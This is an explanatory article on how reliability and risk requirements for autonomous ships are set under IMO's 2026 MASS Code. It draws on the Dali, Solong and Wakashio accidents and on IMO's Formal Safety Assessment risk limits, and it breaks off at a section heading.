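# Reliability requirements for autonomous ships whose failures can cause collisions, oil spills or deaths

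## What an autonomous ship is and who decides that it is safe

On an autonomous ship, automation or remote control does some or all of the work that an onboard crew would otherwise do, such as navigating, running the engines or mooring. The ship may sail with nobody on board or with a crew that does the rest. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for international shipping, calls these ships maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. In May 2026 it adopted a safety code for them, the MASS Code, whose full text is in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026).

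A ship with fewer people on board, or none, depends more on its equipment. Before the ship sails, somebody has to judge whether that equipment is reliable enough, and somebody needs the authority to keep it from sailing if it isn't.

### Autonomy function by function

IMO considers a ship autonomous when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that people on board would otherwise carry out. Automation alone is not enough, since conventional ships have carried autopilots for generations and many run their engine rooms unattended at night. The distinction is blurry, because an autopilot also augments a helmsman. In practice, much depends on the ship's government, because the Code applies when that government finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for the ship.

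A process is "autonomous" if its designers have built and verified it to determine control actions under specified conditions without human intervention. A control action can be any step in gathering information, analysing it, making a decision and acting on it. "Remote operation" means that people still operate the function, but from outside the ship, usually at a remote operations centre on land.

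Both labels apply to individual functions, even when people on board handle the rest. A ship with an engineer in the engine room and software steering it is autonomous in navigation and conventional in machinery. The division can also change during a voyage. For example, a crew may take the ship out of harbour and hand over to the software in open water. Because a ship has no single level of autonomy, it is more useful to ask which function is autonomous, in which part of the voyage, and who or what supervises it and from where. In *MASS Momentum*, Michael Kei (2026) of the American classification society ABS similarly describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people, on board or ashore.

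### The ships sailing today

Most of the best-known autonomous ships have people on board. *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship belonging to the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara, has operated commercially since spring 2022 on an 11-nautical-mile route between Herøya and Brevik. Yara says the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023, and that a crew of three stayed on board afterwards because of regulatory issues. Kongsberg, the Norwegian technology company that monitors the ship from Horten, says in an undated account, *The first electric autonomous ship ever*, that the crew began at five and fell to three, with a cut to two planned once the technician moves ashore.

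Supervision from land has expanded in small steps. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the project won approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and of two vessels per operator in October. In February 2026 a trial began with three vessels, *Yara Birkeland* and the food distributor ASKO's cargo ships *Marit* and *Therese*, with the operator ashore coordinating with bridge teams on board. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that *Marit* still had two people aboard in July 2026 while it awaited final approval.

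China's *Zhi Fei*, a container ship about 110 metres long, entered service between Qingdao and Dongjiakou in April 2022. It was designed with three modes, in which a crew, a shore station or the ship itself navigates. It first docked autonomously in February 2026, almost four years after entering service, which shows that a ship's functions can become autonomous at different times. *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports the operator's figure of 30 percent fewer crew than a conventional ship, but gives no head count.

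*Reach Remote 1* is a 24-metre crewless vessel that does survey and inspection work for the offshore energy industry. In Kongsberg's *Remote control*, a vice president of the project describes operating it hundreds of kilometres offshore with nobody on board. Japan has been running trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres in the second stage of a national project called MEGURI 2040. IMO (2026) says that the number of crewless or remotely operated ships is limited so far and that the number of successful trials is growing.

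### Who decides

Every merchant ship flies the flag of a state, and that state's government approves the ship. Maritime law calls this government the Administration. An Administration often delegates technical work to a classification society, which sets engineering rules for ships and sends surveyors to inspect the ships. Under the Code, an autonomous ship should carry a MASS Safety Certificate, which the Administration or an organisation it recognises may issue. The remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

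At the May session, some delegations were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for ships still on trial. Under the text that IMO adopted, the Administration issues them for a period and an area that it specifies.

The Administration works within two older sets of rules. SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974, covers how ships are built and equipped, from fire protection to radio. COLREG, the collision regulations of 1972, covers how ships behave towards each other, including who gives way, what lights they show and how they keep a lookout. An autonomous ship has no privilege over a conventional one at sea. The MASS Code supplements SOLAS and COLREG but does not replace them. If an autonomous ship departs from a SOLAS rule, the company seeking approval has to document the gap and justify its alternative.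 The ship's ordinary certificates then record the exemption or equivalent.

A human master also remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, including when the master is ashore.

### What the MASS Code covers, and when it becomes binding

The Code applies to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS and to their remote operations centres. It does not cover cargo high-speed craft under SOLAS chapter X or any passenger ships. It also excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service.

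The reference to SOLAS chapter I limits the Code's scope to ships on international voyages and, for cargo ships, to those of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. *Yara Birkeland* and *Zhi Fei* run between ports of a single country, so the Code would apply to them on those routes only if their own governments chose to apply it. IMO invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable to vessels below 500 gross tonnage, which would include one the size of *Reach Remote 1*.

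The Code has three parts. Part I gives the purpose, scope and definitions. Part II sets out principles for every ship under the Code, covering matters such as certificates, risk assessment, system design, software and manning. Part III sets goals and functional requirements for particular functions, such as navigation, connectivity, fire protection and machinery. A ship needs to meet only the Part III chapters that match the functions being certified.

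The body of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes parts I and II as prescriptive and part III as goal-based, but some of part II is less prescriptive than that description suggests. Under its paragraph on reliability, systems should perform their required functions effectively for the operating period that the manufacturer specifies, up to predetermined maintenance intervals, but the paragraph gives no failure rate. The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which leaves the applicant and the Administration to turn that level into a number.

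Approval runs through five steps:

1. preliminary design development, in which the company seeking approval describes the ship and its intended use;
2. preliminary design approval, which ends with a plan for testing the ship;
3. testing and simulation, along with any other agreed means of verifying and validating the design;
4. final approval, once the results show that the ship meets the agreed requirements;
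5. operation.

The steps may overlap. The list includes operation because a later change to the ship's equipment or use can reopen the affected part of the risk assessment.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. IMO plans an experience-building phase in which governments apply it and report what they learn. The working group at the May session ran out of time to discuss a framework for that phase, so the Committee invited proposals for its next session. That session is due to meet from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Until then, there is no agreed list of the data, including data on failures, that autonomous ships should report.

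The rest of the timetable depends on that work. IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030, and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. These dates could slip. The road map includes a check on whether the code is mature enough, which could change the date of entry into force, and some delegations argued in May that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

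### Faults, failures and rates

Engineers who judge whether a ship is dependable enough distinguish between faults and failures. In the definitions that IMO adopted, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail, and a failure is the loss of the item's ability to perform its specified function. A worn bearing in a pump is a fault, and the pump fails when it stops delivering water. Maintenance can prevent the failure if someone notices the worn bearing in time.

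The failure rate, written λ (lambda), is the number of failures to expect per hour of operation among items that are still working. The mean time between failures is the average operating time from one failure to the next. If the failure rate stays constant, the mean time between failures is simply 1/λ, and the probability that an item runs for a time t without failing is

R(t) = exp(-λt)

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose a radar has a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours, so that λ is 0.0001 per hour. (The figure is invented for the arithmetic.) On a voyage of 20 days, or 480 hours, R = exp(-0.048), which is about 0.953. The radar fails on roughly one such voyage in 21.

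For a radar with a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours, the formula gives R = exp(-1), or 37 percent, at t = 10,000 hours, so most such radars will have failed by then. People often misread the mean time between failures as a period during which an item will probably keep working.

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that losing one does not lose the function. If the ship carries two of these radars, they fail independently and nobody repairs either at sea, both are lost on about one voyage in 455. Most of the gain from the second radar depends on that independence. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several systems meant to back each other up. Suppose both radars share a power supply with a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, ten times that of either radar. Failure of the supply alone would disable both radars on about one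 voyage in 209, more than twice as often as they would both fail independently. Adding a third radar to the same supply would barely help.

The formula also assumes that an item fails at a constant rate. This ignores wear and defects that show up in the first weeks of service, so the formula suits electronics better than pumps and engines. It suits software least, because a programming error has no failure rate of its own and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, in every copy at once. IMO defines systematic failure as the consequences of inadequate work processes at any stage of a system's life. A programming error missed because of poor checking would be an example. The Code calls for redundant subsystems that can cope with systematic failures as well as broken components, so two identical copies of a program are not enough.

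### One ship that loses a radar

A component can fail without putting the ship in danger, and the Code has terms for the conditions between a component failure and danger to the ship. An invented example shows how these terms fit together.

Suppose a small container ship has an autonomous navigation system that uses two radars and a set of cameras. The ship's concept of operations is a document that sets out what the ship does, where, and who or what performs each task. It describes an operational envelope, the capabilities and limits within which the whole ship can operate safely. The envelope includes the route, weather, traffic density and foreseeable breakdowns that still allow the ship to operate. Each system on board has a narrower operational design domain, the conditions in which that system works as intended. This ship's designers defined the navigation system's domain to require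 both radars.

Suppose one radar's antenna stops turning. The navigation system is now outside its design domain, and it should be able to detect this itself. The ship as a whole is still inside its envelope, because the designers foresaw the loss of one radar and showed that the ship can continue safely in clear weather, at reduced speed, using the other radar and the cameras. IMO counts this degraded state as part of normal operation.

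Then fog comes down and the cameras stop being useful. Operating in fog with only one radar is outside this ship's envelope, so the ship has to enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. Here that might mean slowing to the lowest speed at which it can still steer while a remote operator takes over. The ship should notify the operator and anyone on board of the change. If it can't stay within the fallback state either, say because the link to shore drops, it follows a contingency plan. A ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in what IMO calls an unsafe state, which can lead directly to an accident.

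The designers choose these boundaries, and the Administration accepts or rejects them. Under IMO's definition, a design domain can include component failures, so the designers could have defined the navigation system's domain to include sailing on one radar. If they had, no system would have left its domain when the antenna stopped. The number of degraded states per year can therefore be used to compare two ships only if their designers set the boundaries in the same way.

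The Code is also slightly inconsistent on this point. Its chapter on system design puts "fallback state" in brackets after a phrase about continuing at a reduced performance level. But under the definitions in the chapter on operational context, a ship that continues at reduced performance inside its envelope is in a degraded state. The second usage is safer for drafting requirements because it distinguishes a ship that can continue its voyage from one that cannot.

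## What a failure at sea can do, and what changes when no crew is on board

When a ship loses its steering or its lookout, the amount of harm depends partly on things its designers don't control, such as what lies ahead of the ship and how soon anyone can reach it. These factors make ships unlike most other machines that people now let software control.

### A ship compared with a chat assistant, a car and an airliner

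Momentum is the easiest difference to put into figures. A moving body has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second, and something has to absorb that energy before the body stops. For a ship of 100,000 tonnes at 12 knots, or 6.17 metres per second, this comes to

½ × 100,000,000 × 6.17² ≈ 1.9 billion joules, or 1.9 gigajoules.

A 1.5-tonne car at 100 km/h has about 0.6 megajoules of kinetic energy. The ship, moving at the pace of a cyclist, has roughly 3,300 times as much.

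A 70-tonne airliner cruising at 830 km/h also has about 1.9 gigajoules of kinetic energy, so energy alone doesn't make a ship unusual. The airliner loses most of that energy to air drag during its descent and approach, and touches down at roughly 250 km/h with about a tenth of it left to lose on the runway, where it can brake. A ship has no brakes, so it stops by running its propeller in reverse, which takes a working engine, or by letting the water slow it down. The water's drag weakens as the ship slows. Slowing down early helps a great deal, because halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

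| | Chat assistant or cloud service | Road vehicle | Airliner | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | None | Stops from motorway speed in about 100 metres | Similar energy to a large ship when cruising, mostly lost to air drag before landing | Takes minutes to stop, longer without an engine |
| Harmless stopped state | Usually | Often, at the roadside | Only on the ground | In open water and fair weather |
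| Distance from help | Engineers connect remotely | Usually under an hour | None in flight, then an airport | Hours to days |
| Harm to outsiders | Through users, or services that depend on it | Other road users | People on the ground, rarely | Other ships, bridges, ports and coasts |
| Undoing the damage | Often, from a backup or an earlier version | Not deaths or injuries | Not deaths or injuries | Not deaths or injuries, and oil can stay on a coast for years |
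| Failure data | Very large, with logs of each request | Very large mileage | Tens of millions of flights a year | Sparse, and very sparse for autonomous ships |

The table simplifies. A hospital can suffer badly when a cloud service stops, a leaked secret stays leaked, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard. But the operator of a chat assistant can nearly always switch it off while working out what went wrong, whereas a ship's operator can do that only in some places. With its engine off in the mid-Atlantic on a calm day, a ship can drift for hours at little risk. Upwind of a reef, or in a channel that leads under a bridge, it has no safe way to stop unless its anchor holds. Ten minutes without propulsion can therefore be a nuisance or a disaster, and a reliability requirement that ignores the ship's location will be too strict for some places or too lax for others.

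Distance from help makes a failure at sea worse. The fishing vessel *Argos Georgia* sank on 23 July 2024 about 190 nautical miles east of Port Stanley in the Falkland Islands, and 13 of the 27 people on board died. According to MercoPress' *Foundering of Argos Georgia with the loss of 13 lives* (2026), which summarises the British investigation, a hatch in the ship's side opened unexpectedly, the crew couldn't close it, and open doors let the flooding spread. A rescue ship making 15 knots needs nearly 13 hours to cover 190 nautical miles. If an autonomous ship with nobody on board failed at that distance, it would wait just as long for the first person who could attempt a repair.

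Ships also provide less reliability data than chat services or aircraft. A chat service can try a change on a small share of its users and count the errors the same day, and airlines fly large numbers of a few aircraft types. Shipyards often build ships singly or in short series, so experience with one design only partly applies to the next. IMO also describes the number of crewless and remotely operated ships as limited.

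Software also differs from a human crew in that a programming error is present on every ship that runs the program, whereas one tired officer does not make officers on other ships tired. If the conditions that trigger a fault arise on average once in 100 years of one ship's operation, the fault will take effect about every six months across 200 ships with the same software. A rate that sounds acceptable for one ship may therefore not be acceptable for the fleet. One correction repairs every copy, but this prevents repeated failures only if somebody finds the fault early.

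### The *Dali*, 2024: a loose wire and a bridge

The container ship *Dali* left Baltimore shortly after midnight on 26 March 2024 with 21 crew and two harbour pilots on board. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the failure to one signal wire. A label band over the collar at the wire's end had kept the wire from going fully into its terminal block. At 01:25:00 the wire lost its connection and a circuit breaker opened, cutting low-voltage power to the steering pumps, most of the lights and the pump that cooled the main engine. Eight seconds later the engine shut down automatically because its cooling water had lost pressure.

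The ship was then about a kilometre from a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge.

| Time before impact | Distance to the bridge | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 9 s | 975 m | 8.9 knots | Low-voltage power fails |
| 3 min 11 s | 740 m | 8.5 knots | The electrician restores power by hand |
| 2 min 5 s | about 460 m | 7.9 knots | Power fails again |
| 1 min 33 s | over 286 m | over 7.5 knots | The electrician restores power again |
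| 59 s | 200 m | 7.2 knots | The bow starts to run into mud |

*Dali* displaced 112,383 tonnes and had about 1.2 gigajoules of kinetic energy when the power failed. Three minutes later it still had about two thirds of that energy, although it had been without propulsion for nearly all of that time.

The second blackout had a different cause. The two running generators drew fuel through a flushing pump designed for cleaning pipes during maintenance. The pump had no backup and did not restart by itself after losing power, so when the first blackout stopped it, the generators ran short of fuel. The same arrangement had caused a blackout in port the day before.

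The crew's response was mixed. The electrician found the open breakers and closed them within a minute, which the NTSB considered timely. When the senior pilot asked whether the ship still had steering, the second mate and the helmsman said it did, although none of the three steering pumps had power at that moment. The bosun at the bow could not release the anchor brake when ordered to. The most valuable act was the senior pilot's call to his dispatcher, about a minute after the first blackout, to have the bridge closed. The call took about seven seconds, and police blocked the traffic 48 seconds before the ship hit. Nobody warned the eight people working on the bridge, and six of them died. One person on the ship had a minor injury.

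More automation would clearly have helped in one respect. The breakers had an automatic mode that would have restored low-voltage power in 10 seconds instead of 58, but the crew had left them in manual. The NTSB investigators concluded that the automatic mode would not have prevented either blackout but would have given the crew more time. It is hard to say whether those 48 seconds would have saved the bridge, since the crew would still have had to restart the main engine. A system that monitored the steering pumps could also have given the pilot a correct answer.

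Automation stopped the *Dali*'s engine. Shutting down an engine that has lost its cooling is sensible if the aim is to protect the engine, but it is a poor choice when the ship is a kilometre from a bridge pier. An autonomous ship will have many such protective shutdowns, and its designers have to decide for each one when the ship's safety comes before the machine's. Ships can also share a hardware fault, much as they can share a software fault. The *Dali* investigators recommended that the builder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, find every active ship it had built with the same engine and shutdown setting.

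Much of the harm was due to problems ashore. The NTSB calculated that the bridge's risk of collapse from a ship collision was almost 30 times the threshold in American design guidance, and the bridge's owner had never calculated that risk. Replacing the bridge will cost an estimated 4.3 to 5.2 billion dollars. The ship's designers could have treated the channel under the bridge as a place where losing power was especially dangerous, even though they could not have strengthened the bridge itself.

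### The *Solong*, 2025: a working ship and no lookout

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship *Solong* ran into the side of the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* at about 16 knots, although nothing important seems to have broken on *Solong*. The 130-metre ship was heading from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam with a crew of 14, and its master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on watch. The tanker had 23 people and more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. It was visible on *Solong*'s radar display for 36 minutes before the collision, according to The Independent's *Ship captain jailed over fatal crash off Yorkshire coast*.

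The impact broke open one of the tanker's cargo tanks. Fuel spilled into the sea and over *Solong*'s bow, gCaptain reported from the investigators' interim findings. Both ships caught fire. Mark Angelo Pernia, an able seaman working at *Solong*'s bow, died, and rescuers picked up the other 36 people from the two ships. The pollution could have been much worse. IMarEST, the marine engineers' professional institute, reports in *Watchkeeping in spotlight after Solong and Stena Immaculate disaster* that most of the fuel is thought to have burned or evaporated quickly, but that plastic pellets from *Solong*'s cargo washed up on the Norfolk coast.

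A jury convicted Motin of manslaughter. He said that he had seen the tanker, had tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering at a distance of one nautical mile, and had pressed the wrong button. Before sentencing him, the judge rejected this account and found it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout, probably from before the radar first picked up the tanker, and had not noticed it until impact or just before (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*). The judge added that sounding the general alarm would surely have saved Pernia.

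That ruling settles the facts for sentencing, a narrower question than what caused the accident. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB, 2025) set out to examine fatigue, manning, maintenance and the use of the area as an anchorage, as well as the lookout.

Still, this looks like an accident that an autonomous navigation system should prevent. The other ship was large and stationary, and the radar had already detected it. *Solong*'s autopilot didn't help because an ordinary autopilot holds a heading regardless of what lies ahead. The ship had a bridge watch alarm, which checks that somebody is on the bridge and awake, but Motin routinely sailed with it off. Baker made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision, and he was probably right to be careful, because an officer can be awake and on the bridge without keeping a lookout.

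Motin's excuse was rejected, but the hazard is real. People do lose track of which mode a machine is in, and they have more chances to do so on a ship that passes control between software, a remote operator and people on board than on one with two buttons.

### The *Wakashio*, 2020: a change of route and an oil spill

The bulk carrier *Wakashio*, about 300 metres long, ran onto a coral reef off the south-east coast of Mauritius on 25 July 2020. It was sailing towards Brazil without cargo but carried nearly 4,000 tonnes of fuel. All 20 crew members survived.

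Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, the Japanese company that had chartered the ship, published its findings in December 2020. The original plan was to pass 22 nautical miles from the island. Two days before the grounding, the crew reduced this distance to 5 nautical miles, and on the day itself they tried to pass about 2 nautical miles away to pick up a mobile phone signal. Their chart's scale was too small to show the distance from the coast and the water depth accurately, and they kept a poor lookout by eye and by radar.

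The worst harm came twelve days later, on 6 August, when the hull began to leak before salvors had emptied the tanks. About 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil spilled into lagoons and mangroves and onto beaches. The ship broke in two on 15 August.

A reliability target for machinery would not have prevented this accident, because the ship went where its crew steered it. Automation could have helped by keeping the ship on the 22-mile route or by rejecting a new route for which it had no adequate chart. With no crew on board, nobody would have been looking for a phone signal either. But a person ashore can draw a bad route just as easily, and software that follows that route will steer the ship onto the reef. Once *Wakashio* was aground, having a crew on board was not enough to prevent the spill, so it's hard to argue that their absence would have made the spill much worse.

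### What "human action contributed" means

Accounts of accidents like these often lead to the argument that people cause most accidents, so ships without people will have fewer. The supporting figure usually comes from casualty statistics. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) cites the latest ten-year count from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), published in 2025. Of the casualties and incidents that authorities in the European Union and the European Economic Area investigated between 2015 and 2024, 54.2 percent involved at least one human action as an accident event.

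An accident with "at least one" human action can also include an equipment failure, which may remain when the human action is removed. *Dali* is outside the European count, but it would fit the category because people placed the label band badly, chose the flushing pump and left the breakers in manual. People still install the wiring and choose the settings on a crewless ship.

On 19 July 2024 the tanker *Hafnia Nile* hit the anchored tanker *Ceres I* east of Malaysia, killing one person and injuring two. The officer of the watch had left the wheelhouse to do paperwork, so the collision can fairly be labelled "human action". But according to Schuler's (2026) summary of the Singaporean investigation, *Fatal South China Sea Collision*, he had flown overnight to join the ship and had less than two hours of unbroken rest in the 38.5 hours before his watch. The collision alarm was silent on one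 radar and off on the other. The crew of *Ceres I* saw the ship coming but never called it by radio. If the officer had worked from a desk on land, he might well have slept better, since he would not have had to fly to the ship, but he could still have been tired or muted an alarm.

There is a deeper problem with the percentage, which is that it counts failures and leaves out rescues. Nobody opens a casualty investigation because an engineer smelled hot insulation and switched off a pump. Let A be the number of accidents in a conventional fleet and H the number that would disappear along with the crew. Let R be the number of faults that crews now catch and that would become accidents without them, and S the number of new accidents that software and remote operation would cause. The crewless fleet would then have

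A − H + R + S

accidents. The EMSA figure puts a rough ceiling on H. Out of 100 accidents like those investigated, removing the crew could remove at most about 54, and probably fewer, because some of the human actions take place in shipyards, in offices or on the other ship. The figure gives no information at all about R or S. If together they exceed 54, the crewless fleet has more accidents than the one it replaced.

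Human lookouts may still not be good enough. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* reports that, after several serious collisions in 2024, MAIB called for a fundamental reassessment of how people keep watch. H is probably large for collisions and groundings, but people quote it as if it were the whole calculation.

### One hundred accidents replayed without a crew

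The best-known attempt to go beyond the percentage is by Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the Assessment of Potential Impact of Unmanned Vessels on Maritime Transportation Safety*. They used reports on 100 accidents to conventional ships to judge whether each accident would have been as likely if the ship had been unmanned. They then assumed the accident had still happened and judged whether the consequences would have been better or worse with nobody on board.

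They concluded that collisions, groundings and other navigational accidents would probably become less frequent. Fires, structural failures and similar accidents could end much worse, because nobody would be on board to fight the fire or contain the flooding. Gezer and colleagues draw on this work when they warn that the accidents that remain may be more severe.

This result is useful but fairly weak evidence for a reliability target. The sample contains only accidents, so, like the casualty statistics, it omits the times when a crew stopped a fault from becoming an accident. It also cannot include accidents that only unmanned ships would have, such as a collision after the link to shore is lost. And large unmanned merchant ships did not exist in 2017, so the three authors had to assume what whatever replaced the crew would be able to do, and a more optimistic or pessimistic reader could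 give different answers from the same report.

What survives these objections, in my view the reader's safest takeaway for design, is the split between frequency and consequence.

Suppose removing the crew halves the number of accidents but triples the average harm from each. Expected harm, which is frequency multiplied by consequence, then rises by half. Whoever sets the requirement needs to know both the frequency and the consequence, and needs a way of putting a value on deaths and spills.

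### The crew as repairers and rescuers

After the ferry *Stena Estrid* struck a jetty while berthing, about 500 tonnes of water came in through the damaged hull. The people on board braced the hull from inside, pumped water out and shifted ballast, according to The Maritime Executive's *MAIB Reports on Ferry-Jetty Incident That Holed Hull and Caused Flooding*. A remote operator could start the pumps and shift the ballast if the ship had suitable valves and sensors, but bracing the hull requires people on board.

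Repair at sea often means that somebody goes to the place, sees what is wrong and improvises. *Dali*'s electrician did a simpler version of this when he closed the breakers. With no crew, the designers have to foresee the fault and install the remedy before the ship sails, or make sure the ship can survive until somebody arrives.

Keeping a small crew doesn't fully solve this. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, written for EMSA, Øie, Norstein and colleagues (2020) examined designs for a ferry, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going one, each with high automation, few operators and a bridge that is empty some of the time. Industry experts identified hazards in a two-day workshop, and the team then built fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. One worry was that more sensors would produce more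 alarms than a few people could investigate. The operators might acknowledge each alarm without investigating it, leaving the ship to sail with several hidden faults. A damaged cargo hatch, for example, is harmless in calm water but dangerous in a storm. These are experts' judgements about designs on paper, and they don't include an estimate of how often such failures would happen, but the *Argos Georgia* accident shows how dangerous an insecure opening in the hull can be.

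Crews also rescue people from other vessels. On 25 April 2024 the tanker *Apache* collided with the trawler *Serinah* in the Firth of Clyde, and the trawler sank rapidly. MarineLink's *Tanker Didn't Stop After Trawler Collision* (2026) reports that the tanker sailed on until the coastguard reminded its crew of their duty to help. By the time the crew launched a rescue boat, the three fishermen had reached their liferaft, and a lifeboat took them ashore. Having a crew on board does not guarantee help, but *Apache* had a boat and people who could launch it once they were reminded by radio. A crewless ship could report the position, stand by and perhaps shelter a liferaft from the waves, but lifting an exhausted person out of the water is much harder to automate.

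### The case for the empty ship

The strongest safety argument for removing the crew is that an accident cannot kill people who are not on board. This holds even if the software navigates no better than a crew does. Pernia, for example, would not have been at *Solong*'s bow. The gain could be large on remote routes in cold water, where an evacuation can kill people who survived the original accident.

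How much removing the crew reduces the danger depends on who was at risk in the first place. If nobody had been on board *Dali*, the six people on the bridge it hit would still have been in its path. On 19 September 2025, an uncrewed survey boat called X18 collided with the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* in a wind farm off Felixstowe. X18, which was 4.58 metres long and weighed 840 kilograms, sank. *Iceni Legend* took in water but returned to port without assistance, according to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), which does not yet give a cause. The three people on board *Iceni Legend* were the only ones in danger, and they were lucky that X18 was so small.

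Some of the risk also moves to the people who respond when a ship gets into trouble. In August 2020 a tug that had been working on the *Wakashio* clean-up sank in bad weather, and at least three of its crew died. When a crewless ship breaks down far from land, somebody may have to climb aboard from a small boat to repair it or take it in tow, even if the fault is one that an engineer on board would have fixed.

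Without a crew to endanger, a ship can more freely put itself at risk to spare others. For example, its software can run it aground on a mudbank to avoid hitting a ferry. The grounding could still spill fuel or cargo, so this works better for a battery-powered ship carrying fertiliser than for a tanker full of jet fuel.

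## Setting how rare serious accidents must be

The MASS Code's general standard is the safety expected of a conventional ship. A designer can't build a steering system to that standard alone, because she needs to know whether a serious collision may happen once in 100 years of one ship's operation or once in 10,000. The Code also rules out intolerable risk while a ship is in a fallback state, but IMO defines intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, without giving a threshold for either.

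The company seeking approval and the Administration can use absolute limits from an older set of IMO guidelines, or estimate how often conventional ships have accidents and hold the new ship to the same rate. The Code's wording favours the comparison with conventional ships, but the absolute limits are still useful, partly because using them requires the analyst to specify whose deaths are counted.

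### Where the absolute limits come from

The limits come from IMO's guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment (FSA). An analyst using FSA identifies hazards, estimates their risks, lists ways to control them, compares costs with benefits and recommends a decision. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the method partly to the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. The United Kingdom brought the idea to IMO in 1993, and IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002. Two IMO committees have since approved a third revision of the current text, according to *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS).

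IMO wrote the FSA guidelines to help governments make rules for whole classes of ship, so anyone who applies them to one ship is using them beyond their intended purpose. In *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), Germany and IACS wanted the text to state that FSA is a way of developing regulations, not a technique for assessing risk. The MASS Code's chapter on risk assessment refers readers to five documents for methods, but not to the FSA guidelines. An applicant can still propose the FSA limits, but can use them only if the Administration accepts them.

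### Limits on the risk to one person

The first set of limits concerns individual risk, the probability that a particular person dies in a year because of the ship. The 2018 edition of the guidelines has these values, which IMO offers as illustrations:

| Person at risk | Intolerable above | Upper limit for a new ship | Negligible below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
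| Passenger | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
| Member of the public ashore | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |

The crew's limit is higher because they choose the work and earn a wage from it. To find a person's individual risk, the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the accident, the probability that it kills that person if they are present, and the fraction of the year they are present. Suppose a ship has a serious accident once in 100 years, each accident has a 5 percent chance of killing any given crew member on board, and each crew member spends half the year on board. The individual risk is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000 per year, which is tolerable for an existing ship but too high for a new one.

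The first row does not apply to a ship with nobody on board. The people who remain at risk are on other ships, on bridges and in ports, and individual risk is a poor measure of the danger to them. For example, if the ship would hit a bridge once in 10,000 years and kill everyone on it, a driver who spends five minutes a day on the bridge has a risk of death of about 1 in 2.9 million per year. That risk counts as negligible, but it does not reflect how many people a single collision could kill.

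The table also has no row for the crew of another merchant ship, such as the 23 people on *Stena Immaculate*. They accepted the risks of working at sea, but they didn't agree to share the sea with ships run by somebody else's software, so the stricter limit for the public seems the better choice for them.

### Limits on accidents that kill many people

For risk to groups, the guidelines use a curve that plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. The limit is inversely proportional to N, so the limit for accidents that kill at least ten people is a tenth of the limit for those that kill at least one.

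The height of the curve comes from the average number of deaths that society is prepared to accept per ship-year, which is one ship operating for one year. Adding up F(N) for every N gives that average. If F(N) = F(1)/N and the worst possible accident kills M people, then

average deaths per ship-year = F(1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

Suppose the acceptable average is 0.01 deaths per ship-year (an invented figure) and the worst accident would kill a crew of 20. The sum in brackets is then about 3.6, so F(1) is 0.0028 per ship-year and F(10) is 0.00028, which means one accident with at least ten deaths in about 3,600 ship-years. Risk is intolerable above ten times this curve and negligible below a tenth of it.

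Analysts calculate the average by multiplying the number of deaths per unit of output elsewhere in the economy by the value that the ship's trade produces, so a trade that produces more value is allowed more deaths. That is defensible for a crew, whose work creates the value, but harder to defend for people outside the trade, such as the road workers killed when a ship struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge.

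A crewless ship also needs a different M, because its own crew no longer sets the worst-case number of deaths. The worst case might now be the loss of a ferry with 1,000 people on board. With the same average of 0.01 deaths per ship-year, an accident that kills at least 100 people must happen no more than once in about 75,000 ship-years. No fleet of autonomous ships will soon have a record long enough to confirm such a figure, and an analyst may be tempted to leave the event out. Germany and IACS proposed a warning that a catastrophe with no historical data should stay in the assessment however rare it is.

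### What a prevented death is worth

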